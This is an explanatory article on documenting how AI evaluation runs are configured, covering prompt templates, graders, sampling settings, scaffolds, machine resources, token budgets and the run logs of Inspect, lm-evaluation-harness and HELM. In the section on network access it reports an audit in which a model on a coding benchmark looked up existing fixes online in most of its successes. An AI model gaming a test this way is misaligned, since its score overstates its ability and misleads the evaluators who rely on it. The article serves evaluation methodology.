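# Recording how an AI evaluation was run: run headers, reconstructed metadata and unknown settings

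## What an evaluation run is and why its settings matter

In an AI evaluation, software gives a model a fixed set of tasks, collects its answers and scores them. The score depends on the model, but also on how the evaluator worded the tasks, how the model generated its answers and what rule the evaluator used to mark them right or wrong. Publications often leave out these details, even though differences in them can make two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

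LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is the standard example of why evaluation settings matter. That year, readers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that the model scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. The benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To find the cause, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three MMLU programs on the same models. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, and 63.6% with the code written by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. It scored 48.8% with the version of EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness that produced the leaderboard's first numbers. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported 63.4%.

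The difference between HELM and EleutherAI scores varied by model, so adding 15 points to every entry would not have corrected the leaderboard. Falcon 40B scored only about 4 points lower with the EleutherAI program than with HELM, which moved it ahead of LLaMA 65B, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored almost 8 points higher. Volunteers later rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match Berkeley's, so "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" can refer to either of two scoring methods unless the evaluator also gives the commit, the identifier of one saved version of the code.

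### One question, from prompt to score

A run is one complete execution of an evaluation, with one model, one set of tasks and one configuration. One MMLU question that Hugging Face used is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option is A, that the crisis damaged support for the American economic model.

The harness is the software that sends tasks to the model and collects and scores the answers. It reads this question from a file and inserts it into a prompt template, the fixed text around every question. Berkeley's and HELM's templates opened with a line naming the subject, and HELM's also put "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's dropped the subject line and added "Choices:" above the options. All three programs normally put five solved examples in front. Differences this small are sometimes harmless, but they can also change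 scores substantially. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining the EleutherAI harness, compared two common prompt styles on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Switching to MMLU's lettered format raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

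The finished prompt goes to the provider, the company or server that runs the model and answers requests. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The choice of provider can change a model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Every model's score differed by provider, and some providers returned empty or cut-off answers.

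The grader, which comes last, is the rule, program or second model that scores an answer. The three MMLU programs used quite different rules. As an invented example, suppose that after the word "Answer:" the model gives probability 0.30 to "The", 0.25 to "A", 0.20 to "C", 0.10 to "B" and 0.05 to "D". Suppose the token log probabilities sum to −21 over the 15 tokens of the full answer A and to −17 over the 10 tokens of the full answer D, with B and C further behind.

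| Grader | What it looks at | Its pick | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | The four letters only | A (0.25) | 1 |
| HELM | The most probable token of all | "The" (0.30) | 0 |
| EleutherAI, January 2023 | The summed log-probability of each full answer | D (−17 against −21) | 0 |
| The same, divided by length | The average per token | A (−1.4 against −1.7) | 1 |

The model's output is identical in all four rows. Each extra token's log-probability lowers the total, so a plain sum favours short answers, which a harness may or may not correct for. According to Biderman and colleagues, MMLU results also shift by several percentage points depending on whether the evaluator averages over all questions or over the 57 subject scores.

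Agent benchmarks, unlike MMLU, need a scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, including its tools, prompts, loop and limits. The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to store evaluation results in one common format, lists scores on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with a scaffold named CORE-Agent and 77.8% with Claude Code. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1%, than with Claude Code, where it scored 42.2%.

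### Sampling settings

Berkeley's grader read the probabilities directly. Many commercial providers do not expose them, so evaluators have the model write out an answer instead. The sampling settings, which control how the model generates output, can then affect the answer.

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable token. If one word is *r* times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is *r*^(1/*T*) times as likely at temperature *T*. Take two possible next words with probabilities of 80% and 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1:

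| Temperature | Odds | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 6% |
| near 0 | practically no contest | 100% | 0% |

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches *p* and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.75, the 20% word above could never appear.

The maximum tokens setting caps the length of the output. A model that hits the cap before it states its answer usually gets no credit, even if the answer would have been correct. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper attempt at GPQA Diamond. Some providers set lower limits than that.

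The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so that a second run can in principle make the same draws again.

Reasoning effort sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists five levels, from low to max. If an evaluator leaves the setting alone, the model uses its default, which varies by model. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, while the models before it default to medium. Reasoning can also limit which other settings are available. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature while reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM, which makes software that routes requests to models.

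A model may not run with the settings the evaluator requested. The requested setting is the value the evaluator sent, if any, and the effective setting is the value the serving system applied. In Epoch AI's tests, Amazon Bedrock, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, did not correctly receive the reasoning effort for gpt-oss, and the model performed the same at all three requested levels. A log of the requests alone would have shown three different configurations.

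Not every setting affects every score. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions. The LLaMA gap is therefore a poor guide to how much rewording a prompt changes a current reasoning model's score on a simple benchmark. The scaffold and the provider are more likely to affect the score.

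### The run header

A run header is metadata stored with a run, distinct from the individual answers. It records what the evaluator ran, when, on which model and with which settings. It should identify the model by a snapshot, which is a name fixed to one version (`gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`), and not only by an alias (`gpt-4o-mini`), whose version can change.

The term "run header" is not standardised. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), comes closest to using it. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the header as the log without its samples, which are the records of each task and answer. An Inspect header therefore also contains the aggregate scores. HELM spreads similar information over several files, and Batzner and colleagues use the name "aggregate record".

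Their scheme keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records, each with the name of its harness, so anyone comparing 63.7 with 48.8 would see at once that different software produced them. In 2023, finding that out took an investigation and three sets of reruns.

### Three reasons to keep the settings

Someone may want the settings to repeat the same run, to check whether a fresh run leads to the same finding, or to compare two scores fairly. Stating the aim is safer than relying on "reproducible" and "replicable", because authorities define those words in conflicting ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its two definitions in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. It now says "reproduced" when another team uses the original materials and "replicated" when that team builds its own. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*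 (2019) also ties reproducibility to the original data and code. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for getting results from the same data, code and model. Studies of commercial models may fit neither ACM term, because the model can change between attempts. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) runs into this problem when it tries to repeat published work.

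| Setting | Repeating the run | Same finding, fresh run | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot or weights | Exact snapshot, or the range of models the finding covers | Exact snapshot on both sides |
| Test items | Same items, same order | Same benchmark or same kind of task | Same items on both sides |
| Prompt template and examples | Exact text | Enough detail to write an equivalent | Same, or a stated difference |
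| Sampling settings | All, with the seed | All but the seed | Same, or a stated difference; no seed |
| Provider and software versions | All | Provider; harness version if the scoring depends on it | Same, or evidence that they do not matter |
| Scaffold and grader | Exact versions | Tools, limits and scoring rule | Same, unless they are what is under test |
| Number of runs and their spread | Useful as a check | Needed | Needed |

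Repeating a run requires the most information about how it was done, and some of that information is hard to anticipate. Batzner and colleagues reran public HELM evaluations locally. For one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, they used the same input files, seed and HELM configuration. But their run drew 1,000 entirely different examples, because a newer version of pandas, a library for handling data tables, ordered the rows differently. All 1,000 example IDs still matched, so comparing IDs would have missed the difference.

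Even a complete header does not guarantee identical output. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but answers can still vary between runs, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a more realistic standard, under which a repeat succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results over many runs.

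A team that only wants to know whether a finding holds up can ignore the seed and the pandas version, because a finding that holds with only one particular seed isn't worth much. The team does need to know the scope of the claim. "LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B on MMLU" was true under two of the three programs in 2023, so the scoring rule belongs in the finding. Choices made after the run also matter. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* audits its own ranking of eight model variants and traces several results to undocumented decisions, including how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable.

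For a fair comparison, the two runs' headers have to match. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats two runs as comparable only if they are meant to differ solely in the thing under study, and reports a difference in scores only when it exceeds the spread among repeated runs. This rule is sensible, but matching settings can still favour one model. Biderman and colleagues measured GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy at 72.4% with one prompt style and at 26.5%, roughly what guessing would give, with the lettered style. A comparison run only in the lettered style would treat both models identically but be a poor measure of what GPT-NeoX knows.

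### Recorded, reconstructed, unknown

Each setting in a header is recorded if a person or program wrote it down during the run, reconstructed if someone inferred it afterwards from evidence, and unknown if nobody has established it. A missing-value code can indicate why a setting is unknown.

Biderman and colleagues reconstructed the prompt style behind Mixtral-8x7B's published ARC Challenge score because they could find no documentation of it. They tried several styles, and only the lettered one gave results consistent with the published score, so they concluded that the developer had probably used it. That is good evidence, but it is still an inference, and a header should label it as one.

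Filling in an unknown setting with whatever seems usual can be wrong, because defaults differ between programs. Epoch AI examined four public programs for GPQA Diamond. One defaults to a temperature of 0, the value many people would assume, while two default to 0.5 and one to 1. Batzner and colleagues rule out such guesses in their format. A contributor who does not know a parameter omits it, and the record shows that it is missing.

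A guess stored as a recorded value does more harm than a gap, because later readers cannot tell it from a fact. An analyst who sees a gap can set the run aside, try several possible values or look for the old log, but has no reason to do so if the field holds a plausible number. Suppose an archive holds 60 runs. Of these, 20 are recorded at temperature 0 and have an average score of 70, 20 are recorded at temperature 1 and average 64, and 20 have no recorded temperature but actually ran at temperature 1 and also average 64. An analyst who leaves out the last 20 finds the true difference of 6 points. If a colleague has already filled in the blanks with 0, the temperature-0 group averages 67, the difference shrinks to 3, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the archive.

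## Choosing which settings to record

Settings usually go missing from the record because nobody decided before the run that they were worth keeping. A workable rule is to record anything that could change the score and anything someone would need to run the evaluation again. Because that covers a lot, it helps to start with the settings that affect scores most and the ones nobody can recover later.

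Those two criteria often pick out different settings. The scoring rule can move a score by 15 points, as it did for LLaMA 65B, but an evaluator who has kept the model's answers can often mark them again under another rule. The date of a run doesn't affect the score by itself, but without it nobody can work out which version an alias pointed to. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, notes that other teams can repeat its grading from the saved files, but that a new agent run won't produce the same transcripts because the model samples its output and works on a live machine. The raw answers and transcripts are therefore the first things to save, although they are stored beside the header, not in it.

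The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for independent evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group of government bodies, asks for full logs plus the model version, provider, code commit and all relevant settings. It describes the order of priority for an evaluator with few resources as an open question. Experiments that change one part of the setup at a time can help answer that question.

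### Prompts, temperature and request format

Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on GPQA Diamond and found a 6-point spread in scores. The spread was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. At a score of about 77%, a single pass through the benchmark has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so a real effect of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

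So the case for recording the temperature does not rest on a large measured effect. It rests on the fact that the benchmark's name says nothing about the value. The four public programs that Epoch AI examined differ in more than their temperatures:

| Program | Default temperature | Instruction to the model | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 (models behind an API) | Think step by step | None |
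| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Think step by step; put the letter on the last line | Varies by model; none for reasoning models |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 (from the command line) | Give the letter | None |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | Put the letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." |

Two of these programs use a temperature of 0.5, so a header that gave only "GPQA Diamond, temperature 0.5" would fit both. But they send a reasoning model different text. One asks the model to think step by step, while the other instead adds a system message, the standing instruction that precedes the question.

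The request format is easier to overlook. Nearly every provider accepts requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so it is convenient for testing many models with one program, but some models score lower with it. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that switching to its newer Responses format raised its results on a coding benchmark by up to 3%. It also cites MiniMax's report of a 23-point difference between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If even a few models show a difference as large as MiniMax's, the request format should rank well above temperature among the settings to record.

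### Scaffolds

For agents, the scaffold has larger and better documented effects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and a model passes a task if its fix satisfies the project's tests. According to Epoch AI, switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The post doesn't give the number of scaffolds or runs behind these maxima, so they show how large the effect can get but are weak evidence of its usual size.

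*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an earlier review, lists individual cases of scores changing with the scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-Agent and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Some scaffolds write several candidate fixes and choose among them, so part of a scaffold's apparent advantage may come from making more attempts.

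These models are old, and scores on the benchmark are now close to the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September with a simple scaffold, so a more sophisticated one could add at most three points. For current models on unsaturated tasks, the best evidence is *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models in seven scaffolds (it calls them harnesses) on the same 274 office and software tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

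The scaffold can also change which model scores higher. In Yao and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code, but Kimi-K3 led by half a point in OpenCode. Each combination ran only once per task, so the half-point lead isn't meaningful, but chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of an 8.7-point lead.

How often models change order between scaffolds depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Its reliability estimate was 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947. Even on CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 change places between two scaffolds, so a high overall estimate doesn't mean that every pair of models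 keeps its order.

The safe choice is to store the scaffold's exact version and its whole configuration, because nobody can yet say which parts of a scaffold matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases such as a 14- to 16-point gain for Grok 4 from a change of scaffold, and an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2. But public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, and according to the paper, the data can't isolate the components responsible.

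### The machine and its network

An agent that writes and runs code also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. The company ran one Claude model under six resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting killed a task's container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) as soon as it exceeded the recommendation. Runs under the most generous setting, which had no cap, scored 6 points higher than runs under the strictest (p < 0.01).

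Raising resources from the strict setting to three times the recommended amount cut the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but did not change the score significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the agents that crashed were already heading for a wrong solution. Raising resources further cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, because agents could now use memory-intensive approaches. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a full set of data-science packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before these models have written any of their solution, but a model that does the mathematics with Python's standard library can still finish.

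The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic varied memory on 227 problems with ten samples of each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Scores for Anthropic's other Claude models moved in the same direction by different amounts, and the company has not rigorously tested models from other companies. A header that records only "4 GB of memory" is ambiguous, because container software has one parameter for the memory it guarantees and another for the level at which it kills the container. Two evaluators can both follow the benchmark's recommendation but set the kill level differently, which is why Anthropic's scores disagreed with the official leaderboard.

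Network access can matter more than memory. When a benchmark is built from public bug reports, the real fix is usually online, and sometimes also in the later history of the project's code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and blocked access to the history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the drop. A run header should record internet access and history access separately.

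### Budgets and attempts

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reran agents at a range of token budgets and found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In AISI's own cybersecurity suite, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Extra tokens helped less when agents couldn't check their own work, as on HealthBench, a medical test where every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

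A token cap also affects comparisons, because newer models make better use of a large budget. The full study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets. One of AISI's measures is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million, so either figure would mislead a reader who didn't know the budget.

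A token limit also needs a description of which tokens count toward it and what happens when a model exceeds it. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* setup, a model may use 2 million tokens plus 20 million more that it rereads from a cache, and a model that exceeds either limit must submit whatever it has. An evaluator who counted cached tokens toward the 2 million, or who failed every model that exceeded a limit, would be running a stricter test with the same stated limit of 2 million tokens.

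The number of attempts per task matters partly because scores are noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. A score from a single attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A reader who doesn't know whether a score comes from one attempt or averages ten can't judge whether a 3-point lead is real.

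The other reason is that evaluators combine attempts in different ways. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves every task in a benchmark with probability 0.4 and that the attempts are independent. With five attempts per task, three common rules give very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts | 0.4 | 40% |
| Solved if any attempt succeeds (pass@5) | 1 − 0.6⁵ | 92% |
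| Solved if at least three attempts succeed | 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 | 32% |

All three are legitimate measures of something. A header that gives "5 attempts" without the rule doesn't tell the reader which.

### Excluded tasks

Evaluators often drop tasks that won't run on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and lists incompatible software versions and tests that need network access among the typical problems with the rest. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

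Recording the number of excluded tasks lets readers calculate the largest effect the exclusion could have on a score. Leaving out 16 of 500 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 points. For example, the score would rise by that much if a model solved all 484 remaining tasks and would have failed the other 16. Recording the task names also lets readers measure the effect on models whose per-task results are available. Epoch AI removed the same 16 tasks from GPT-5 Mini's results on a public leaderboard and found that the score moved from 59.9% to 59.8%.

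Task names become more valuable if someone later finds problems with the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An evaluator who recorded results by task name, rather than only the total, can drop the broken tasks and recompute an old score in minutes instead of paying for a new run.

### Short lists and long lists

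Several groups have turned observations like these into lists of fields, and they disagree about length. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, propose ten fields for systems that chain several steps together:

- system type
- base model, with its version and decoding parameters
- generation prompts
- evaluation prompts
- judge configuration
- retrieval setup (the documents the system searches, and the state of their index)
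- tools and APIs
- intermediate traces
- evaluation protocol
- randomness controls, including the number of runs

They wanted a minimal list, and they justify each field by the finding that at least a quarter of the 55 papers they audited left it out or described it poorly. Such an audit is a good way to find out what authors forget but a weaker guide to what changes a score, and it can reveal only the omissions the auditors looked for. The card has no field for the run date, the provider or the excluded tasks.

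Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, settle on five fields for agent runs: benchmark identity, harness specification (the scaffold and its environment), inference settings, cost and a breakdown of failures. They started with a longer list and merged entries they couldn't clearly separate. The five fields are headings for a template of 34 entries, which is longer and more exact than the ten-field card. For example, the template includes a container's digest, a code computed from its contents, because a container's tag can stay the same while the contents change. It includes the run date because providers silently move aliases to new versions. "Greedy decoding" (always taking the most probable token) is not a sufficient entry for the inference settings, since it leaves out the serving software, the token cap and the number of attempts.

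Even with 34 entries, the template has no field for reasoning effort, network access or memory limits. It also accepts a hash of the system prompt in place of the text. Readers can use a hash to check whether two prompts are identical, but they can't recover the prompt from it.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) deals with the length of the list by dividing settings into required and recommended. For any model, researchers must report the exact version, the parameters they configured and the date of the study. They should also report default values, since a provider may change them later, along with fingerprints that identify the serving configuration and any quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision). A separate guideline requires researchers to publish their prompts.

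The ranking has some support among reviewers. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed programme committee members of three leading conferences. Of the 89 whose answers it analysed, 82% called the exact model version essential and about 69% said the same of the exact prompts. The questionnaire had no item on sampling settings, although five people mentioned them, so the survey doesn't show where temperature would rank.

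The strongest argument for a short list is that people have to fill it in. Korn and colleagues suspect that strict page limits push authors to leave out details, and a form with 60 boxes encourages people to leave blanks or, worse, guess. This argument is much weaker when the harness writes the file because, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, once a team has set up its software to produce the record, each additional record takes almost no extra work.

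How long the record should be depends on who supplies the values. Software can store every setting it has access to, including defaults that nobody chose. The part that a person writes should be short and cover only what the software can't detect, such as why the evaluator dropped 16 tasks, or whether the run was a rehearsal or the final test. A paper can then print the few settings that matter most for its claim and point to the full record for the rest.

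### A tiered list

The lists below put each setting in one of three tiers. Tier 1 settings have moved scores by several points in tests, determine what the score measures, or are hard to recover after the run. Tier 2 settings have smaller or less certain effects, or leave evidence in other records. Tier 3 settings mainly help to explain an odd result. The measurements come from different models and benchmarks, so the order is a judgement, and an evaluator who has measured a setting's effect on a particular benchmark should use that result to choose its tier.

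The first list is for question answering, and everything in it also applies to the other two kinds of evaluation.

| Tier | Setting | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model name sent, and name the provider returned | An alias can move to a new version |
| 1 | Provider and request format | The same model can score differently through each |
| 1 | Date and time of the run | Helps to establish which version an alias meant |
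| 1 | Reasoning effort | More effort generally raises scores, and defaults differ by model |
| 1 | Maximum output tokens | An answer that hits the cap usually scores zero |
| 1 | Full prompt, with system message and solved examples | Programs for the same benchmark send different text |
| 1 | Harness commit, plus any options changed for the run | The commit fixes the templates, defaults and scoring rule; it does not contain the changes |
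| 1 | Benchmark version and names of excluded tasks, with reasons | Readers can bound the effect or recompute the score |
| 1 | Attempts per task and the rule for combining them | The same attempts can give 32%, 40% or 92% |
| 2 | Temperature and top-p, or a note that the evaluator sent neither | The effect may be small, but defaults range from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Treatment of errors and retries | Some evaluators count a failed request as a wrong answer |
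| 2 | Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| 2 | Quantization and serving software, for a model the evaluator hosts | Both can change the output |
| 2 | Purpose of the run | Keeps rehearsals out of the final results |
| 3 | Seed | Brings a repeat closer without guaranteeing a match |
| 3 | Tokens used and cost | An unusually low count may reveal cut-off answers |

In a model-graded evaluation, the evaluator has to document both the model being tested and the grader. Epoch AI notes that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on the score. The choice of model to play the user in a simulated conversation can too, so that model needs the same entries.

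| Tier | Additional setting | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grader's model name, provider and date | A new grader can change the score while the answers stay the same |
| 1 | Grader's full prompt and marking scheme | They define what counts as correct |
| 1 | Grader's raw verdicts | Readers can check individual marks, and a rerun may not reproduce them |
| 2 | Grader's temperature, reasoning effort and token cap | Evaluators often leave them at defaults that nobody wrote down |
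| 2 | Number of verdicts per answer and the rule for combining them | A majority of three graders can overrule a single one |
| 3 | Agreement with human markers on a sample | Helps to tell a weak model from a harsh grader |

An agentic evaluation adds the scaffold and the machine. If a model also grades the agent's work, the grader's entries apply as well.

| Tier | Additional setting | Reason to record it |
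|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffold version and full configuration | Gaps of 5 to 10 points are common, and nobody knows which parts cause them |
| 1 | Tools available to the agent | Removing tools can raise a score as well as lower it |
| 1 | Network access, and access to later code history | The agent may be able to look up the solution |
| 1 | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and what happens at each limit | A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first |
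| 1 | Memory and processor power, both guaranteed and maximum | The extremes differed by 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| 1 | Container digest | A tag can point to different contents later |
| 2 | Snapshot of any documents the agent searches | A changed collection gives the agent different evidence |
| 2 | Number of infrastructure failures | Separates crashes from wrong solutions |
| 2 | Method of shortening the history when the context fills up | The agent may lose information it still needs |
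| 3 | Number of tasks running at once | Heavy load can slow responses and trigger time limits |
| 3 | Counts of failures by type | A sudden rise in one type points to a fault in the setup |

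## Writing the run header while the run happens

Sampling settings alone often can't explain why two runs disagree. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of evaluation by model graders, compared a new run of a generation script with an archived one. The archived summaries listed a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 1,024 new tokens, all of which matched the new run. But they left out the context length, the stop tokens, the checkpoint (the saved set of model weights) and the chat template (the fixed markup that a program adds around each message before the model reads it). The study couldn't compare the runs on any of these, so the cause of the discrepancy remains unknown. The original run had to use some value for each, and saving those values at the time would have taken almost no effort.

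### Four steps in order

Before the run starts, the evaluator finalizes the configuration. The harness should merge the settings from configuration files, command-line options and its own defaults into one complete list, and run from that list. The evaluator also commits any code changes and gives the run a unique ID before it starts. If the evaluator changes settings during the run, no single list describes the whole run.

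Some changes during a run are reasonable, such as raising a time limit when the provider is slow. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect keeps the launch values and adds an entry for each change with the time, the author and a reason. A function can then compute the run's final configuration. The old values still apply to tasks that finished before a change, so Inspect also stores the token, message and time limits with each sample.

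The harness then writes the header, with the status "started", before it sends the first request. If it waits until the end, a crash can leave the run without a header. The source code in EleutherAI's *Entry Points* shows this weakness in EleutherAI's harness. Its main function, `simple_evaluate`, adds the model arguments, seeds, code commit and software environment to the results only after all requests and scoring have finished.

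A header written late can also be wrong. Python generally loads a program's code near the start, but `simple_evaluate` looks up the commit at the end. If a developer switches to another branch during a six-hour run, the results can record the commit of code that never ran.

As answers arrive, the harness saves the facts about each request. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a system for simulating personas, stores the raw response, the parsed output, the elapsed time, the number of retries and the token usage for every call. Saving the raw response lets an evaluator parse the answers again after fixing a bug in the parser. The harness also saves the provider's request ID, which lets the provider look up that request. This information is unavailable later unless someone saved it, and it is the main evidence for what the provider did with a request.

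When the run ends, the harness closes the header with a final status, the end time and counts of errors, retries and exclusions. Without these, a run that stopped at item 300 of 400 can look like a complete run on a smaller benchmark. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations with model graders, stores the expected number of items, so a mismatch with the number of rows in the answer file reveals an interrupted or filtered run. The harness should also close the header after a failure. If it can't, for example because the machine lost power, the status stays at "started", which correctly marks the run as unfinished.

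### What Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM write

Inspect writes one log for each task it evaluates (a "task" here is a whole benchmark, and its items are "samples"). The main parts are:

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status` | Started, success, cancelled or error |
| `eval` | Task version, model, dataset, generation settings, limits, package versions and code revision |
| `plan` | The steps that produced the answers, with their parameters |
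| `results` and `stats` | Scores, sample counts, start and end times, token usage |
| `error` | The error that stopped the run, if one did |
| `config_updates` and `log_updates` | Changes during the run, and edits to tags and metadata afterwards |
| `samples` | Each item's input, messages, output, scores and errors |

A log can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect can read the header without loading the samples. The code revision consists of the repository's address, the commit and a flag named `dirty`, which is true if the folder contained uncommitted changes or untracked files. The command `inspect log export-config` turns a log into a configuration file for a new run. That file restores the settings, but the evaluator still has to install the same code and packages.

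By default, Inspect keeps the exact request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that failed. UK AISI says this is enough to check that the right content is being sent, and a flag turns on full logging. The dataset entry lists the sample IDs but has no hash of the samples' contents, so a mismatch like the one in Batzner and colleagues' HELM rerun could go unnoticed. Inspect also has no dedicated field for a container's digest, although an evaluator can add the digest to the free-form metadata.

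EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness returns a results dictionary that, according to its *Python API*, contains the scores, the configuration and version of each task, the number of solved examples in the prompt and the number of items. `simple_evaluate` adds the general configuration, four random seeds, the commit, the start time and details of the environment and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The dictionary also includes the individual answers by default when someone calls the harness from Python, but command-line users have to request them with `--log_samples`.

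Comparing the stored task configurations is safer than relying on the task version. Under EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, task authors should raise the version number after any breaking change, but if an author forgets, two results files can both list version 2 even though their prompts differ.

The largest gap is that the saved configuration can omit the system message and chat template. `simple_evaluate` passes these to a separate tracking object, and only if the caller supplied one. EleutherAI's example of saving results from Python doesn't supply one, so the configuration in the resulting file has neither setting, and a reader would have to find them in the saved inputs. The harness also stores a commit but doesn't record whether there were uncommitted changes.

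HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, but its raw results remain public and evaluators will keep coming across its files. Stanford CRFM's *Tutorial*, from the centre that created HELM, describes five for each run:

- `run_spec.json` has the settings for the benchmark, the prompting method and the metrics.
- `scenario.json` describes the benchmark and its items.
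- `scenario_state.json` contains every request to the model and every response.
- `per_instance_stats.json` has the scores for each item.
- `stats.json` has the scores for the whole run.

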